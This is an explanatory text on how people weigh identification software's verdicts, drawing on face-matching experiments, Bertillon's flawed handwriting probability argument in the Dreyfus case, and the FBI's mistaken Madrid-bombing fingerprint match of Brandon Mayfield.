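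When people answer only "same" or "different", researchers can't measure how far the software's advice moved an answer, so they look at the cases where the person and the software disagree. They calculate the share of wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice, and the share of right answers that she keeps after wrong advice. Suppose she starts with 40 wrong answers on which the software is right, and corrects 30 of them. She also starts with 10 right answers that the software contradicts, and keeps 4. Her shares are 75% and 40%. Either share alone would be misleading, because somebody who always follows the software scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and somebody who never follows it scores the reverse.

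If a participant corrects few of her errors, she is underrelying on the software. If she keeps few of her right answers, she may be overrelying on it, unless it is so accurate that she does best by always following it, as with the scan-reading tool in the earlier example.

It also helps to compare the assisted person with the person alone and with the software alone. A reviewer who scores higher with the software than without it has benefited from it. But if the software alone scores higher still, her department would have made fewer mistakes on that task by using only the software.

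### How a label sways the person checking it

Officers who confirm a match by eye usually know the software's answer before they look. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much that knowledge affects people's judgments. They recruited 376 people in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who could match the faces of celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs of strangers. One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer in one group and from a human in the other. The labels had nothing to do with the faces, and each pair was labelled "same person" for about half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the rest.

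The volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of mismatched pairs that had no label, 25% of those labelled "same person" and 17% of those labelled "different people". A false "same person" label made errors more likely, but the volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the pairs with that label.

One explanation is that a label makes people look less carefully. To test it, Howard and colleagues separated how well people told the pairs apart (their sensitivity) from how much resemblance they demanded before answering "same" (their criterion). Let H be the share of true matches that people accept and F the share of mismatches that they wrongly accept. Then

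sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same person" labels and 1.38 with "different people" labels, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.27 with "different people" labels but only 0.05 with "same person" labels. The volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair if the label already called it a match. Telling reviewers to look harder may therefore do little about the problem.

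The label had almost the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person. Switching it from "different people" to "same person" raised the rate of wrongly accepted mismatches by 8.7 percentage points for the supposed computer label and 8.3 points for the supposed human one. Yet 18% of those asked did not trust other people to identify a face, compared with 8% for computers. The similar effects are evidence against the idea that people defer to machines in particular. Any earlier answer seems to make the next reviewer more likely to agree with it, so a second officer who knows what the first one decided is not an independent check either.

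The algorithm's decisions influence people more when faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the test with 150 people and, for one group, drew a mask over one face in each pair. The gap in the criterion between the two labels was 0.45 with masks and 0.21 without. Volunteers who saw masked faces wrongly accepted 33% of the mismatched pairs labelled "same person" but only 13% of those labelled "different people". They made more mistakes than people who saw whole faces but were just as confident.

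Relying on software when less of a face is visible makes sense if the software is accurate. Here the labels were right only half the time, so following them could not help, but the volunteers had no way of knowing that. In a second experiment, Barragan and colleagues gave 334 people an accuracy figure along with the masked faces. The gap in the criterion was 0.16 among those told the algorithm was right 65% of the time and 0.25 among those told 95%. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.45 in the first experiment, so stating the error rate may be an easy remedy, but this compares two separate experiments, and the paper reports a statistically significant reduction only for the 65% figure.

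### Scores beside the candidates

Police facial recognition searches return several candidates, often with a score beside each one. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 volunteers a surveillance image of a supposed armed robber and three candidates with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. The volunteers rated each candidate's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7, and on average they gave higher ratings to candidates with higher scores. The average rating was 4.21 for the candidate with the top score, 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest.

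The scores had no detectable effect on which candidate people chose. Of the 110 volunteers who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84. Each share has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. One reason to suspect such an effect is that fingerprint examiners have favoured whichever print came first when researchers shuffled their candidate lists.

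The paper's claim about decisions is based on a second task, in which Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with made-up biographies. Of the volunteers who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with a record of similar crimes. Another 26.2% chose a man who had supposedly been in prison when the robbery happened, which suggests that many volunteers weren't reading closely. Most also did poorly on an attention check with six statements. The researchers had planned to keep data only from people who made fewer than two errors on it, but just 21 of the 149 met that standard, and they kept everyone's data. They argue that inattention probably weakened the effects, but it also makes the null result for scores hard to interpret.

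More worrying for the police, 74% of volunteers in the task with scores picked one of the three candidates. They could have answered "none of them", which was the right answer because all three were presumably innocent.

A real similarity score carries information that a bare "match" leaves out. Mueller and colleagues showed 54 Londoners the similarity scores of an accurate algorithm, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. Another 56 people saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch", for the same 160 pairs. Both groups improved about equally. But people who saw scores changed their confidence much more when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close, while those who saw only verdicts changed theirs by about the same amount in clear and marginal cases. The verdict-only group also leaned more towards answering "same", which made them more likely to miss an impostor.

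The two groups took part in consecutive experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about some reformers' proposal to hide scores from reviewers. These volunteers, however, knew the scale and the threshold, which were not given with the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case.

### Overruling a better algorithm

In experiments, people who check a face-matching algorithm's answers are usually less accurate than the algorithm alone, because they overturn some of its correct answers. If they always accepted the answers of an algorithm that was 92% accurate, they would be right 92% of the time.

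Hua and colleagues showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, the volunteers gave a first answer, saw the algorithm's answer and gave a final one. They knew the algorithm would be right on 92.3% of pairs. The neural network behind it had got every pair right, so the researchers reversed its answer on the six pairs with scores closest to the threshold. Assistance raised people's average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still 13 points below the algorithm's.

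The published totals allow an estimate of how those points were lost. Volunteers' first answers contradicted the algorithm's roughly 3,400 times. The algorithm was right in about 90% of these disagreements, but the volunteers switched to its answer only about half the time. They rejected its answer about 60% of the time when it was wrong and about 51% of the time when it was right. They were therefore slightly better than chance at telling which advice to reject, but not nearly good enough to justify rejecting so much of it.

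The volunteers finished with about 2,100 wrong answers. In about 1,550 of these, a volunteer had kept a wrong answer although the algorithm gave the right one. In only 138, a volunteer had switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one. In the rest, both had been wrong from the start. Underreliance therefore caused about 11 times as many mistakes as deference. Even the 138 switches were mostly reasonable, since a person who is right 65% of the time should normally follow an algorithm that is right 92% of the time.

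People changed their answers least often when they felt sure. They did so on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed, but on only 7% of those where they had chosen "definitely". Their certainty was not a good sign of being right, since their "definite" first answers were correct only 73.9% of the time, far below the algorithm's known accuracy.

Time pressure made people less accurate on their own, and they gained more from the algorithm's help. When volunteers had two seconds to look at each pair, that help raised their average accuracy from about 63% to 78%. When they had ten seconds, accuracy rose from about 68% to 80%. Volunteers with two seconds also changed their answers more often, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%, partly because they had made more errors that conflicted with the algorithm's answers.

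Hua and colleagues predicted that hurried people would also accept more of the algorithm's mistakes. Wrong advice lowered accuracy, relative to its unassisted level, by 44% with a two-second limit and by 31% with a ten-second limit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because the algorithm gave only two wrong answers at each time limit, so the prediction may still be right.

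The same shortfall appears in easier tests. Carragher and colleagues gave 160 volunteers an algorithm that was right on 95% of face pairs, and reanalysed data from two of Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments.

| Experiment | People | Person alone | Person with algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| Carragher and colleagues, new experiment | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95% |
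| Carragher and colleagues, earlier data | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |

The volunteers in the new experiment knew the algorithm was 95% accurate. On average, they expected to get only 81.5% right with its help, and just 12 expected to do better than the algorithm. Many apparently expected to overrule it and do worse as a result. Without help, the 25 people who thought they were better at the task than the algorithm did no better than the rest. With help, they typically achieved 22% of the improvement possible for them, compared with 60% for the others. A few people got every pair right by correcting both of the algorithm's errors and accepting all its other answers.

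Mueller and colleagues used an algorithm that was right on all 160 pairs, so volunteers had no good reason to disagree with it. The 110 volunteers read that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, but none of them matched its perfect score.

Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues list several possible causes, including an inflated view of one's own ability and distrust caused by the software's past errors. The name may be misleading, because people also give too little weight to advice from other people. These volunteers may not have been averse to algorithms in particular.

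Volunteers moved part of the way towards the answer they saw, both in experiments where a label swayed them and in experiments where they overruled a better algorithm, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Any movement towards Howard's labels was a mistake because the labels were worthless, while moving only halfway towards a 92% accurate algorithm was too little. The danger is that people don't adjust enough to how good the tool is, and a police department can't correct for that unless it knows the tool's error rate on the department's own pictures.

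### Passport staff, facial examiners and cadets

Most of these volunteers had no training in comparing faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people who do it for a living. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for each applicant's face and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. The participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the photographs matched.

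Passport officers who routinely checked an algorithm's lists of possible matches at work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, but would have missed every fraudster. The officers had on average eight years in the job, and those with longer service did no better. Their accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, so an office could probably gain more by testing people before giving them this work than by waiting for them to improve with experience.

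Specialist facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, were right on 69.1% of the lists. They missed about as many true matches as the other participants but picked the wrong face less often. Avoiding wrong picks matters more in police work, because a wrong pick can put an innocent person in jail. But only seven examiners took part, and the study can't show whether training made them better or whether people who are already good at matching faces tend to end up in the job.

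Training might also change how people treat advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on an aircraft identification task. Participants decided whether a plane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

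In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response to information about testing is better evidence of good judgment than their low switching rate, which could also result from stubbornness.

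It's much less clear that West Point's training is the cause. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public, in nine countries, took it in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, and people selected for a military academy may differ from the public in ways the adjustments don't account for.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion, but this figure is a poor measure of how often people reject good advice. Only about half of the trials came with correct advice, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected nearly all of it. It appears to include everyone whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, although the two-stage design is meant to separate them from people who reject advice.

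Neither group in this comparison was significantly more willing to follow an AI than a human analyst, which fits Howard's result. But the full public survey of about 9,000 people found significant differences between types of adviser, so people may be slightly more willing to follow an AI.

### What volunteers in a laboratory can't show

In these experiments, nobody went to jail because of a volunteer's answer, and most volunteers earned a few dollars for a short session whether they were right or wrong. Real consequences could make someone more or less willing to accept a match. A detective with an unsolved robbery may want the match to be true, while one who remembers a wrongful arrest may hesitate over a good lead. None of these experiments put officers under either pressure.

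Most of the pictures were also better than those the police work with. The experiment with masks suggests that people rely on software more when they can see less, but a dark or blurred frame degrades the whole face, not just the part a mask would cover.

The algorithms' mistakes were unrealistic too. In the experiments by Howard and colleagues and Barragan and colleagues, half of the labels were wrong, while the best software errs on well under 1% of good photographs. Researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them, but a reviewer who sees one false match a month may stop looking for them. Barragan and colleagues also say that none of their pairs would have fooled a modern commercial algorithm. Real false matches usually involve two people who look very alike, so police reviewers would probably reject fewer of them than the three out of four that volunteers rejected.

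People also tend to miss things that seldom occur. In an earlier experiment that Mueller and colleagues cite, volunteers missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but missed nearly half of them when only 10% were. Real fraud is rarer still. White and colleagues mention an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If officers wrongly picked somebody from even 10% of the lists without a true match, they would raise about 40 false alarms for every fraudster. White and colleagues suggest measuring errors at that base rate by slipping known matches into the lists that staff check at work.

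These experiments measure how well people judge a match by eye. Their largest gap is that they don't test whether a match makes an investigator less likely to look for other evidence. A volunteer can only look at the faces and decide, but a detective can also request records, such as those from Angela Lipps's bank.

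## Handwriting analysis in the Dreyfus case

In the experiments by Howard and colleagues, a label swayed people about as much when they thought it came from a person as when they thought it came from a computer. In the best-known historical case, Alphonse Bertillon, a Paris police official who used a measuring system, told two French courts-martial, in 1894 and 1899, that Captain Alfred Dreyfus had written a treasonous letter.

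French intelligence had obtained the letter, usually called the bordereau, from a wastepaper basket in the German embassy. It was unsigned and listed military documents that the writer was passing on. Another officer, Major Ferdinand Esterhazy, had written it. The first court-martial sent Dreyfus to Devil's Island for life. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that verdict in 1899, but a second court-martial, at Rennes, convicted him again. The president pardoned him within two weeks, and the Court of Cassation cleared him in 1906.

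### From bones to handwriting

Bertillon joined the Paris police in 1879 as a clerk who copied prisoners' descriptions onto cards. He devised a way to identify prisoners by measuring their bones, which France soon adopted, as did American police, according to IREM de Caen's *Examen critique des divers systèmes graphologiques auxquels a donné lieu le bordereau*. The measurements in his manual, *Identification anthropométrique*, include height, arm span, the length and width of the head, the right ear, the left foot and the left forearm. A repeat offender could give a false name, but his forearm stayed the same length, so a clerk could measure him again, look for a matching card and check the match against the photograph if the card had one. The system worked well enough to stay in use until fingerprinting replaced it.

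Handwriting is a harder problem because it varies with the pen, the paper and the writer's haste. Bertillon was not a specialist in handwriting or mathematics. But the prefect of police asked him on 13 October 1894 to compare the bordereau with Dreyfus's writing, and he gave his opinion the same day. The army arrested Dreyfus two days later.

### The theory of self-forgery

The handwriting in the letter did not match Dreyfus's well. According to Famous Trials' *The Court-Martial of Alfred Dreyfus*, Bertillon conceded that there were marked differences but supposed that Dreyfus had forged his own handwriting. On this theory, if the letter came to light, Dreyfus could cite the differences to deny writing it or the similarities to claim that somebody had framed him.

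In *Testimony of Georges Picquart*, the intelligence officer who later recognised Esterhazy's handwriting said that three of five experts had attributed the bordereau to Dreyfus. But the historian Auguste Molinier and the mathematician Paul Painlevé point out in *Examens critiques d'un mémoire intitulé "Le Bordereau"* that only Bertillon thought it was a forgery. The others who blamed Dreyfus took it for his natural writing.

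Bertillon started from the paper of the bordereau, which was thin enough to trace through. He noticed that repeated words in the bordereau almost matched when one was laid over the other and shifted by 1.25 mm or a multiple of it. Army officers knew that distance from a ruler they used with staff maps, and Dreyfus had worked on the General Staff. Bertillon took the word *intérêt* from a letter by Dreyfus's brother, repeated it end to end to make a chain, and argued that Dreyfus had written the bordereau over this chain as a guide. He used a grid of vertical lines 5 mm apart to try to show the supposed regularity. When many words failed to fit, he added a second chain, set back 1.25 mm from the first.

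Such a loose system could fit almost anything, because every point on a page lies within about 0.6 mm of some multiple of 1.25 mm. Bertillon was also measuring a reconstruction of the bordereau, made by enlarging, reducing, tracing, cutting and retouching photographs. In their *Report of the Experts* (1904) for the Court of Cassation, the mathematicians Gaston Darboux, Paul Appell and Henri Poincaré found that the reconstruction was generally wrong by half a millimetre and in places by one or two. They also counted 41 small adjustments that Bertillon had needed to make the initial letters fit.

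Bertillon, who summed up his method as "when one searches, one always finds", had an explanation for every result, so better measurements would not have made his theory sound. He considered a coincidence damning and the lack of one even more damning, because he took it as a sign that the writer had tried to divert suspicion.

A handwriting match can count as evidence of Dreyfus's guilt only if a mismatch would count against it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that Dreyfus is guilty, and plans to raise it to 80% if the handwriting matches and to 90% if it doesn't. He will end up at 80% or more whatever the comparison shows, so either he should already have been at least 80% sure, or he is misreading one of the two results.

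Bertillon protected the theory in the same way when he saw Esterhazy's handwriting, which looked like the bordereau. He decided that Esterhazy was a stooge who had changed his writing after a newspaper printed a facsimile of the bordereau in 1896. Molinier and Painlevé answered with a draft Esterhazy had written in the same hand in about 1882. Charavay, another expert, had blamed Dreyfus in 1894 but withdrew his opinion at Rennes, saying he had changed his mind because of Esterhazy's writing.

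A spy might disguise his writing, so the idea of self-forgery was not absurd, though Molinier and Painlevé observe that block capitals or a typewriter would have been far easier. Bertillon needed to show that his grid could tell forged writing from natural writing. One expert at Rennes did a rough test on natural writing, applying the same method to a page of Bertillon's own report. The first attempt gave a false positive, "proving" that the page was a forgery.

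### Four coincidences in 26

In 1899 Bertillon put a number on his coincidences, first for the Court of Cassation and then at Rennes. Thirteen words of several syllables appeared twice in the bordereau, which gave 26 beginnings and endings to compare. He found four coincidences and put the chance of each at 0.2. He then calculated

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or about one chance in 600 that natural handwriting would produce them.

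That is the chance of four coincidences in four attempts. He had made 26. If the chance of each is 0.2 and they are independent, the chance of exactly *k* coincidences is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of 26, multiplied by 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(26 − *k*). The chance of at least four is what remains after subtracting the chances of none, one, two and three:

1 − (0.003 + 0.020 + 0.061 + 0.123) ≈ 0.79.

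Natural writing would produce four or more coincidences about four times in five. The average would be 26 × 0.2 = 5.2, so Bertillon found slightly fewer than he should have expected by chance.

The report gives the chance as 0.7 and describes it as 400 times Bertillon's figure. The ratio is closer to 500, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The later legal literature contains a more important error. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, gives 0.7 as the chance of four or more coincidences out of 13, and Kaye (2007), in *Revisiting Dreyfus*, repeats it. The French text, *Rapport de MM. les Experts*, has 26, not 13, and only 26 gives a figure close to 0.7.

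| Places where a coincidence could occur | Average number by chance | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.16% |
| 13 | 2.6 | 25% |
| 26 | 5.2 | 79% |

Accounts also differ on what the coincidences were. Tribe connects them with a supposed code in the letter. A later study that Kaye cites describes them as positions on the grid, as do Molinier and Painlevé, who were writing at the time. In another version, Bertillon counted how often each letter of the alphabet occurred, and Painlevé retorted that the same test would show Racine to be a traitor. Kaye found no such testimony in the trial documents he consulted, and a statistician who searched for the source of the retort never found it.

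When critics pointed out the error, the reply was that there had been more than four coincidences, each with a probability below 0.2. But that would have required a new calculation and did not justify the original one.

Darboux and colleagues saw a deeper problem in how Bertillon had chosen his coincidences. They imagined a letter of 1,000 characters, in which comparing the positions of every pair, horizontally and vertically, gives 999,000 numbers. Someone who studies those numbers for ten years will almost certainly find thousands that look remarkable. The relevant probability is therefore that of Bertillon finding any pattern he would have counted, rather than that of the particular pattern he noticed. A face search of millions of photographs turns up lookalikes for much the same reason, because it makes so many comparisons.

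Even if 0.0016 had been correct, it would not have been the chance that the writing was natural, which also depends on the starting odds, as with a face match. Suppose the odds that a spy would build his letter on a geometrical template were 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that such a letter was certain to show the coincidences, an assumption that favors Bertillon. His figure would multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 0.0016 = 625 and raise the chance of forgery to about 6%. The correct figure multiplies them by 1 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3, which leaves the chance of forgery close to one in 8,000.

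The three mathematicians refused to choose a starting probability because they thought it depended on moral considerations that nobody could calculate. In their view, an expert could say at most by what factor a coincidence increased the likelihood of forgery. They added that even proof of forgery would not have shown that Dreyfus was the forger.

### What the judges made of it

Tribe cited the case to warn that people may give mathematical evidence too much weight because they can't follow it. He relied on the writer Armand Charpentier, who reported that the prosecutor and Dreyfus's own lawyer had not understood a word of Bertillon's demonstration. Charpentier supposed that the judges didn't understand it either but that the scientific language impressed them.

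Kaye objects that this was guesswork. The 1894 trial was closed to the public and left no transcript, and Tribe took a passage about that trial and applied it to the 1899 one. Kaye surveyed the histories and found few that call Bertillon's testimony even slightly persuasive. Dreyfus thought the testimony was the work of a madman and believed it was doing him no harm.

Some evidence suggests that Bertillon's testimony convicted Dreyfus, though much better evidence points to other causes. The journalist Yves Guyot wrote in *La Révision du procès Dreyfus* (1898) that a senior figure, whom he did not name, believed the testimony had been decisive, but this is one man's opinion at second hand. Guyot himself admired Bertillon's work on body measurement but grew more sceptical when Bertillon explained his reasons to him. *Le travail de l'expert en écriture selon Ed. Locard* (Artières, Salle and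 Bustarret, 2022) also describes Bertillon's theory as gaining ground because the other experts could not settle who had written the letter.

Most histories treat the testimony of Major Hubert Henry of army intelligence as the decisive moment of the 1894 trial. In *Alfred Dreyfus in His Own Words*, Dreyfus recalls Henry testifying that a "most honorable personage" had told him there was a traitor in the office. Dreyfus demanded that this person appear in court, but Henry replied that an officer has secrets he can't share. The war minister, General Auguste Mercier, also sent the judges a secret file that the defence never saw. *Quelques dessous du procès de Rennes* (1900) quotes the Court of Cassation's ruling that the evidence, including Mercier's own, proved this. Colonel Maurel, the president of the court, later said that he had read only one of the papers and had made up his mind without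 them, but Captain Freystaetter, another judge, swore that the court had heard the papers read out and discussed.

The judges were also army officers, and their minister, Mercier, had told a newspaper in November 1894, before the investigation was over, that Dreyfus's guilt was absolutely certain. Guyot pointed out that December that an acquittal would look like a verdict against Mercier. Officers seen as disloyal could also be shunned. After Freystaetter testified about the secret file in 1899, officers on the generals' side refused to speak to him, according to The Spectator.

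Antisemitism shaped the case from the start. Dreyfus was Jewish, and part of the press treated his religion as proof of guilt. According to Famous Trials, the intelligence chief, Colonel Sandherr, claimed to see in Dreyfus's character "all the pride and ignominy of his race". Given this prejudice, Bertillon's testimony about grids probably added little to the 1894 verdict. His first opinion may have mattered more to the arrest, which came soon after it, but the officers in charge had already settled on Dreyfus.

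By the time of the Rennes trial, people were already mocking Bertillon. Spectators had laughed at him in 1898 when he testified at the libel trial of the novelist Émile Zola, who had publicly accused the army of framing Dreyfus. *The Times* of London reported that the judges at Rennes did their best to follow him, while the public and the journalists gave up after an hour and went out to the courtyard. Other experts then explained the flaws in his system, and Painlevé read out a letter in which Poincaré identified "colossal errors" in it. The judges still convicted Dreyfus. Molinier and Painlevé thought nobody could tell whether Bertillon had influenced the judges.

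Bertillon's system may have been more useful outside the courtroom. In *Introduction au rapport de Poincaré pour le procès en cassation de Dreyfus*, Mansuy and Mazliak argue that even Dreyfus's fiercest accusers never really took it seriously but found it useful as scientific cover. That may be too sweeping, since General Mercier publicly endorsed the idea that the bordereau was a geometrical drawing. Maurice Bernard, a supporter of Dreyfus, complained in 1904 that people who accepted the rest of the case for his innocence still said "but there is M. Bertillon's expertise". They could judge the other evidence, but they couldn't follow the geometry and suspected it might have some merit.

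### How outsiders could check the method

The nationalist writer Charles Maurras defended Bertillon in 1899 as a misunderstood inventor and complained that his critics were denying him credit for his earlier work. That work showed that he was patient and careful with a ruler, which was a reason to trust his measurements of prisoners but very little evidence that a grid could expose a forgery. If he misidentified a prisoner, somebody had a fair chance of noticing, but nobody had ever given him a set of forged and genuine letters and counted his mistakes.

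The secrecy of the first trial protected Bertillon from outside scrutiny. In 1896 *Le Matin* published a facsimile of the bordereau, so outsiders could compare the handwriting themselves. In April 1899 a Paris newspaper printed his testimony to the Court of Cassation, including his explanation of the method. The mathematicians of 1904 had wide access to the files and the people involved, although they were civilians and the army had kept part of the evidence secret at the earlier trials. They asked Bertillon to redraw his template and the letter in front of them, as he had done at Rennes. He refused, saying that his memory and his hand would fail him.

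Darboux and Appell were already known supporters of Dreyfus, so sceptics had some reason to doubt their neutrality. Poincaré, who wrote the report, had kept more distance from the campaign. Readers did not have to trust any of them about the coincidences, because anyone who knew the formula could redo the calculation. The three mathematicians were also free to write down their conclusions, unlike the detective who cleared Jason Killinger in Reno.

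Dreyfus had been out of prison since the pardon, and Mansuy and Mazliak think the Court of Cassation would probably have cleared him without the report, because the government had finally decided to end the affair.

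## The fingerprint error in the Madrid bombing investigation

Fingerprinting replaced Bertillon's bone measurements, and by the end of the twentieth century many examiners called it infallible. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners had matched his left index finger to a print from the Madrid train bombings. The print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog, gives the fullest account in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). It interviewed about 70 people, but Mayfield and the examiner who formally verified the match declined to be interviewed.

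### Fourth on a list of 20

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag containing detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. The bag had two usable fingerprints on it, and the police sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol.

A print left on an object, called a latent print, is usually a partial and smudged copy of the skin's ridges. Examiners compare it with a clear inked print, relying mainly on the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's laboratory, marked seven such points on one of the Madrid prints. Software then searched databases covering more than 47 million people for prints with a similar arrangement, and returned up to 20 candidates from each, ranked by score. Mayfield ranked fourth on the list from the criminal file.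 His prints were there because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985 over a car burglary, although the charge did not lead to a conviction.

Green decided that the print was Mayfield's and, following normal practice, compared no more candidates. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract, verified the match. Their unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed, although the upper left part of the latent print matched nothing on Mayfield's finger and gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed that part to a separate touch. Two other colleagues looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither finished the comparison.

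The FBI followed Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. Agents found nothing that tied him to the bombings and no record that he had travelled abroad. One agent remarked that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer". The agents still trusted the fingerprint match and looked for explanations that fit it. Perhaps he had flown to Spain under another name, or had touched the bag in America before someone else took it to Spain. The second theory was possible, since a bag can travel without the person who touched it. But the agents were reasoning much as Officer Jager did in Reno, when he looked for a conspiracy that would explain two valid driving licences.

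### The Spanish "negativo"

The Spanish police compared Mayfield's prints with the latent print themselves, and on 13 April they reported the result as "negativo". Green and Wieners re-examined the prints and did not change their conclusion. Two days later the laboratory told investigators that it was "absolutely confident". It had not asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons or given the prints to an examiner who had not already reached a conclusion.

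Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to present the FBI's case. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences they could not explain, including in the upper left part that had bothered Wieners. They agreed only to look again. The government described this meeting so ambiguously in the affidavit supporting Mayfield's arrest that the judge apparently believed the Spanish police had accepted the match.

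The FBI had planned to ask Mayfield for an interview around June, but in early May reporters began asking about an American suspect. Agents arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. US law allows this when someone with relevant testimony might otherwise disappear. He spent two weeks in jail, at first confined to his cell for up to 22 hours a day. On 19 May Kenneth Moses, a fingerprint expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers had picked and the court had appointed, testified that the print was Mayfield's.

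That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to Daoud's right middle finger and the other print on the bag to his thumb. Wieners said his "heart sank" when he saw that Daoud's finger also fitted the upper left part. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May. Four days later, the FBI withdrew its identification but declared that the print was of "no value" for identification. That declaration left Mayfield under some suspicion and undermined the correct Spanish match, which the FBI did not formally confirm until July.

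### Close matches from very large searches

Ten of the points that Green used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud's print in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. In several places a ridge ended on one man's finger and split on the other's, but the latent print was too unclear to show which it had. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight points. Many American laboratories informally treated eight as enough for an identification.

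Eight or ten shared points are strong evidence when the police already suspect someone for other reasons, but much weaker when a computer has picked him out. If one finger in 100 million fit the latent print this well by chance, the chance that any of an innocent suspect's ten fingers fit would be one in 10 million. A search of 47 million people, with about 470 million fingers, would find an average of 4.7 that fit by chance. The true frequency is unknown, and the Office of the Inspector General found no systematic study of it. Examiners call a print that fits this well by chance a close non-match. Face searches produce lookalikes in the same way.

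Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of mistaken identifications, told the office he had come across 25 to 30 such mistakes. All but one began with a computer search. But the board would not have seen the correct identifications that also began with a computer search.

The search software made the mistake possible, but no one trusted it blindly. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought its examiners had put too much faith in the system, but the Office of the Inspector General rejected this for good reasons. Most searches end without an identification, as several others in this case had, and the system had offered a list rather than a single name. Green arguably gave the ranking too little weight. When a search did lead the FBI to an identification, the person identified had one of the top three scores more than 90% of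 the time, so fourth place was a mild reason for caution.

### Reasoning backward from the clear print

Green marked seven points on the latent print for the search before he had seen Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed five of them. He changed three splits to ridge endings and one ending to a split, and moved another ending by one ridge. Each change brought his reading of the latent print closer to Mayfield's print. Four of the five original readings later proved correct because they matched Daoud's finger.

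Green charted five more points that Daoud's finger does not have. All five were in blurred or ambiguous places, and the Office of the Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's print had led Green to see them. With ten points already in agreement, he expected to find more. The additions brought his total to 15, enough for an identification even in countries that require at least 12. The examiners also relied on pores and other tiny details, but they counted those that agreed with Mayfield's print and dismissed those that didn't. None of the details they used matched Daoud's print.

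FBI examiners were supposed to reject a match if they found a single difference that they could not explain. In the Madrid case, they found an explanation for every difference. For example, they attributed the upper left part of the print to a second touch, even though the ridges ran smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. Most of the explanations were plausible individually, but the case for a match was weak because it needed all of them to be true. If a match depends on six independent explanations, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

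Like Bertillon, the FBI's examiners explained away mismatches, but unlike him they had a sound method, and the office thought they could have avoided the error by applying it more strictly. No rule required Green to write down what he saw in the latent print before he looked at a candidate's. The office recommended such a rule because an examiner who later changed a reading would then have to justify the change.

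### What the later examiners added

Massey knew Green's answer when he checked it. Several members of the international panel called this verification "tainted", but the Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that knowing the answer had caused Massey to agree. He had left no notes of his reasoning, and colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him. The office also gave weight to Moses's agreement, since an outsider had no reason to protect the FBI.

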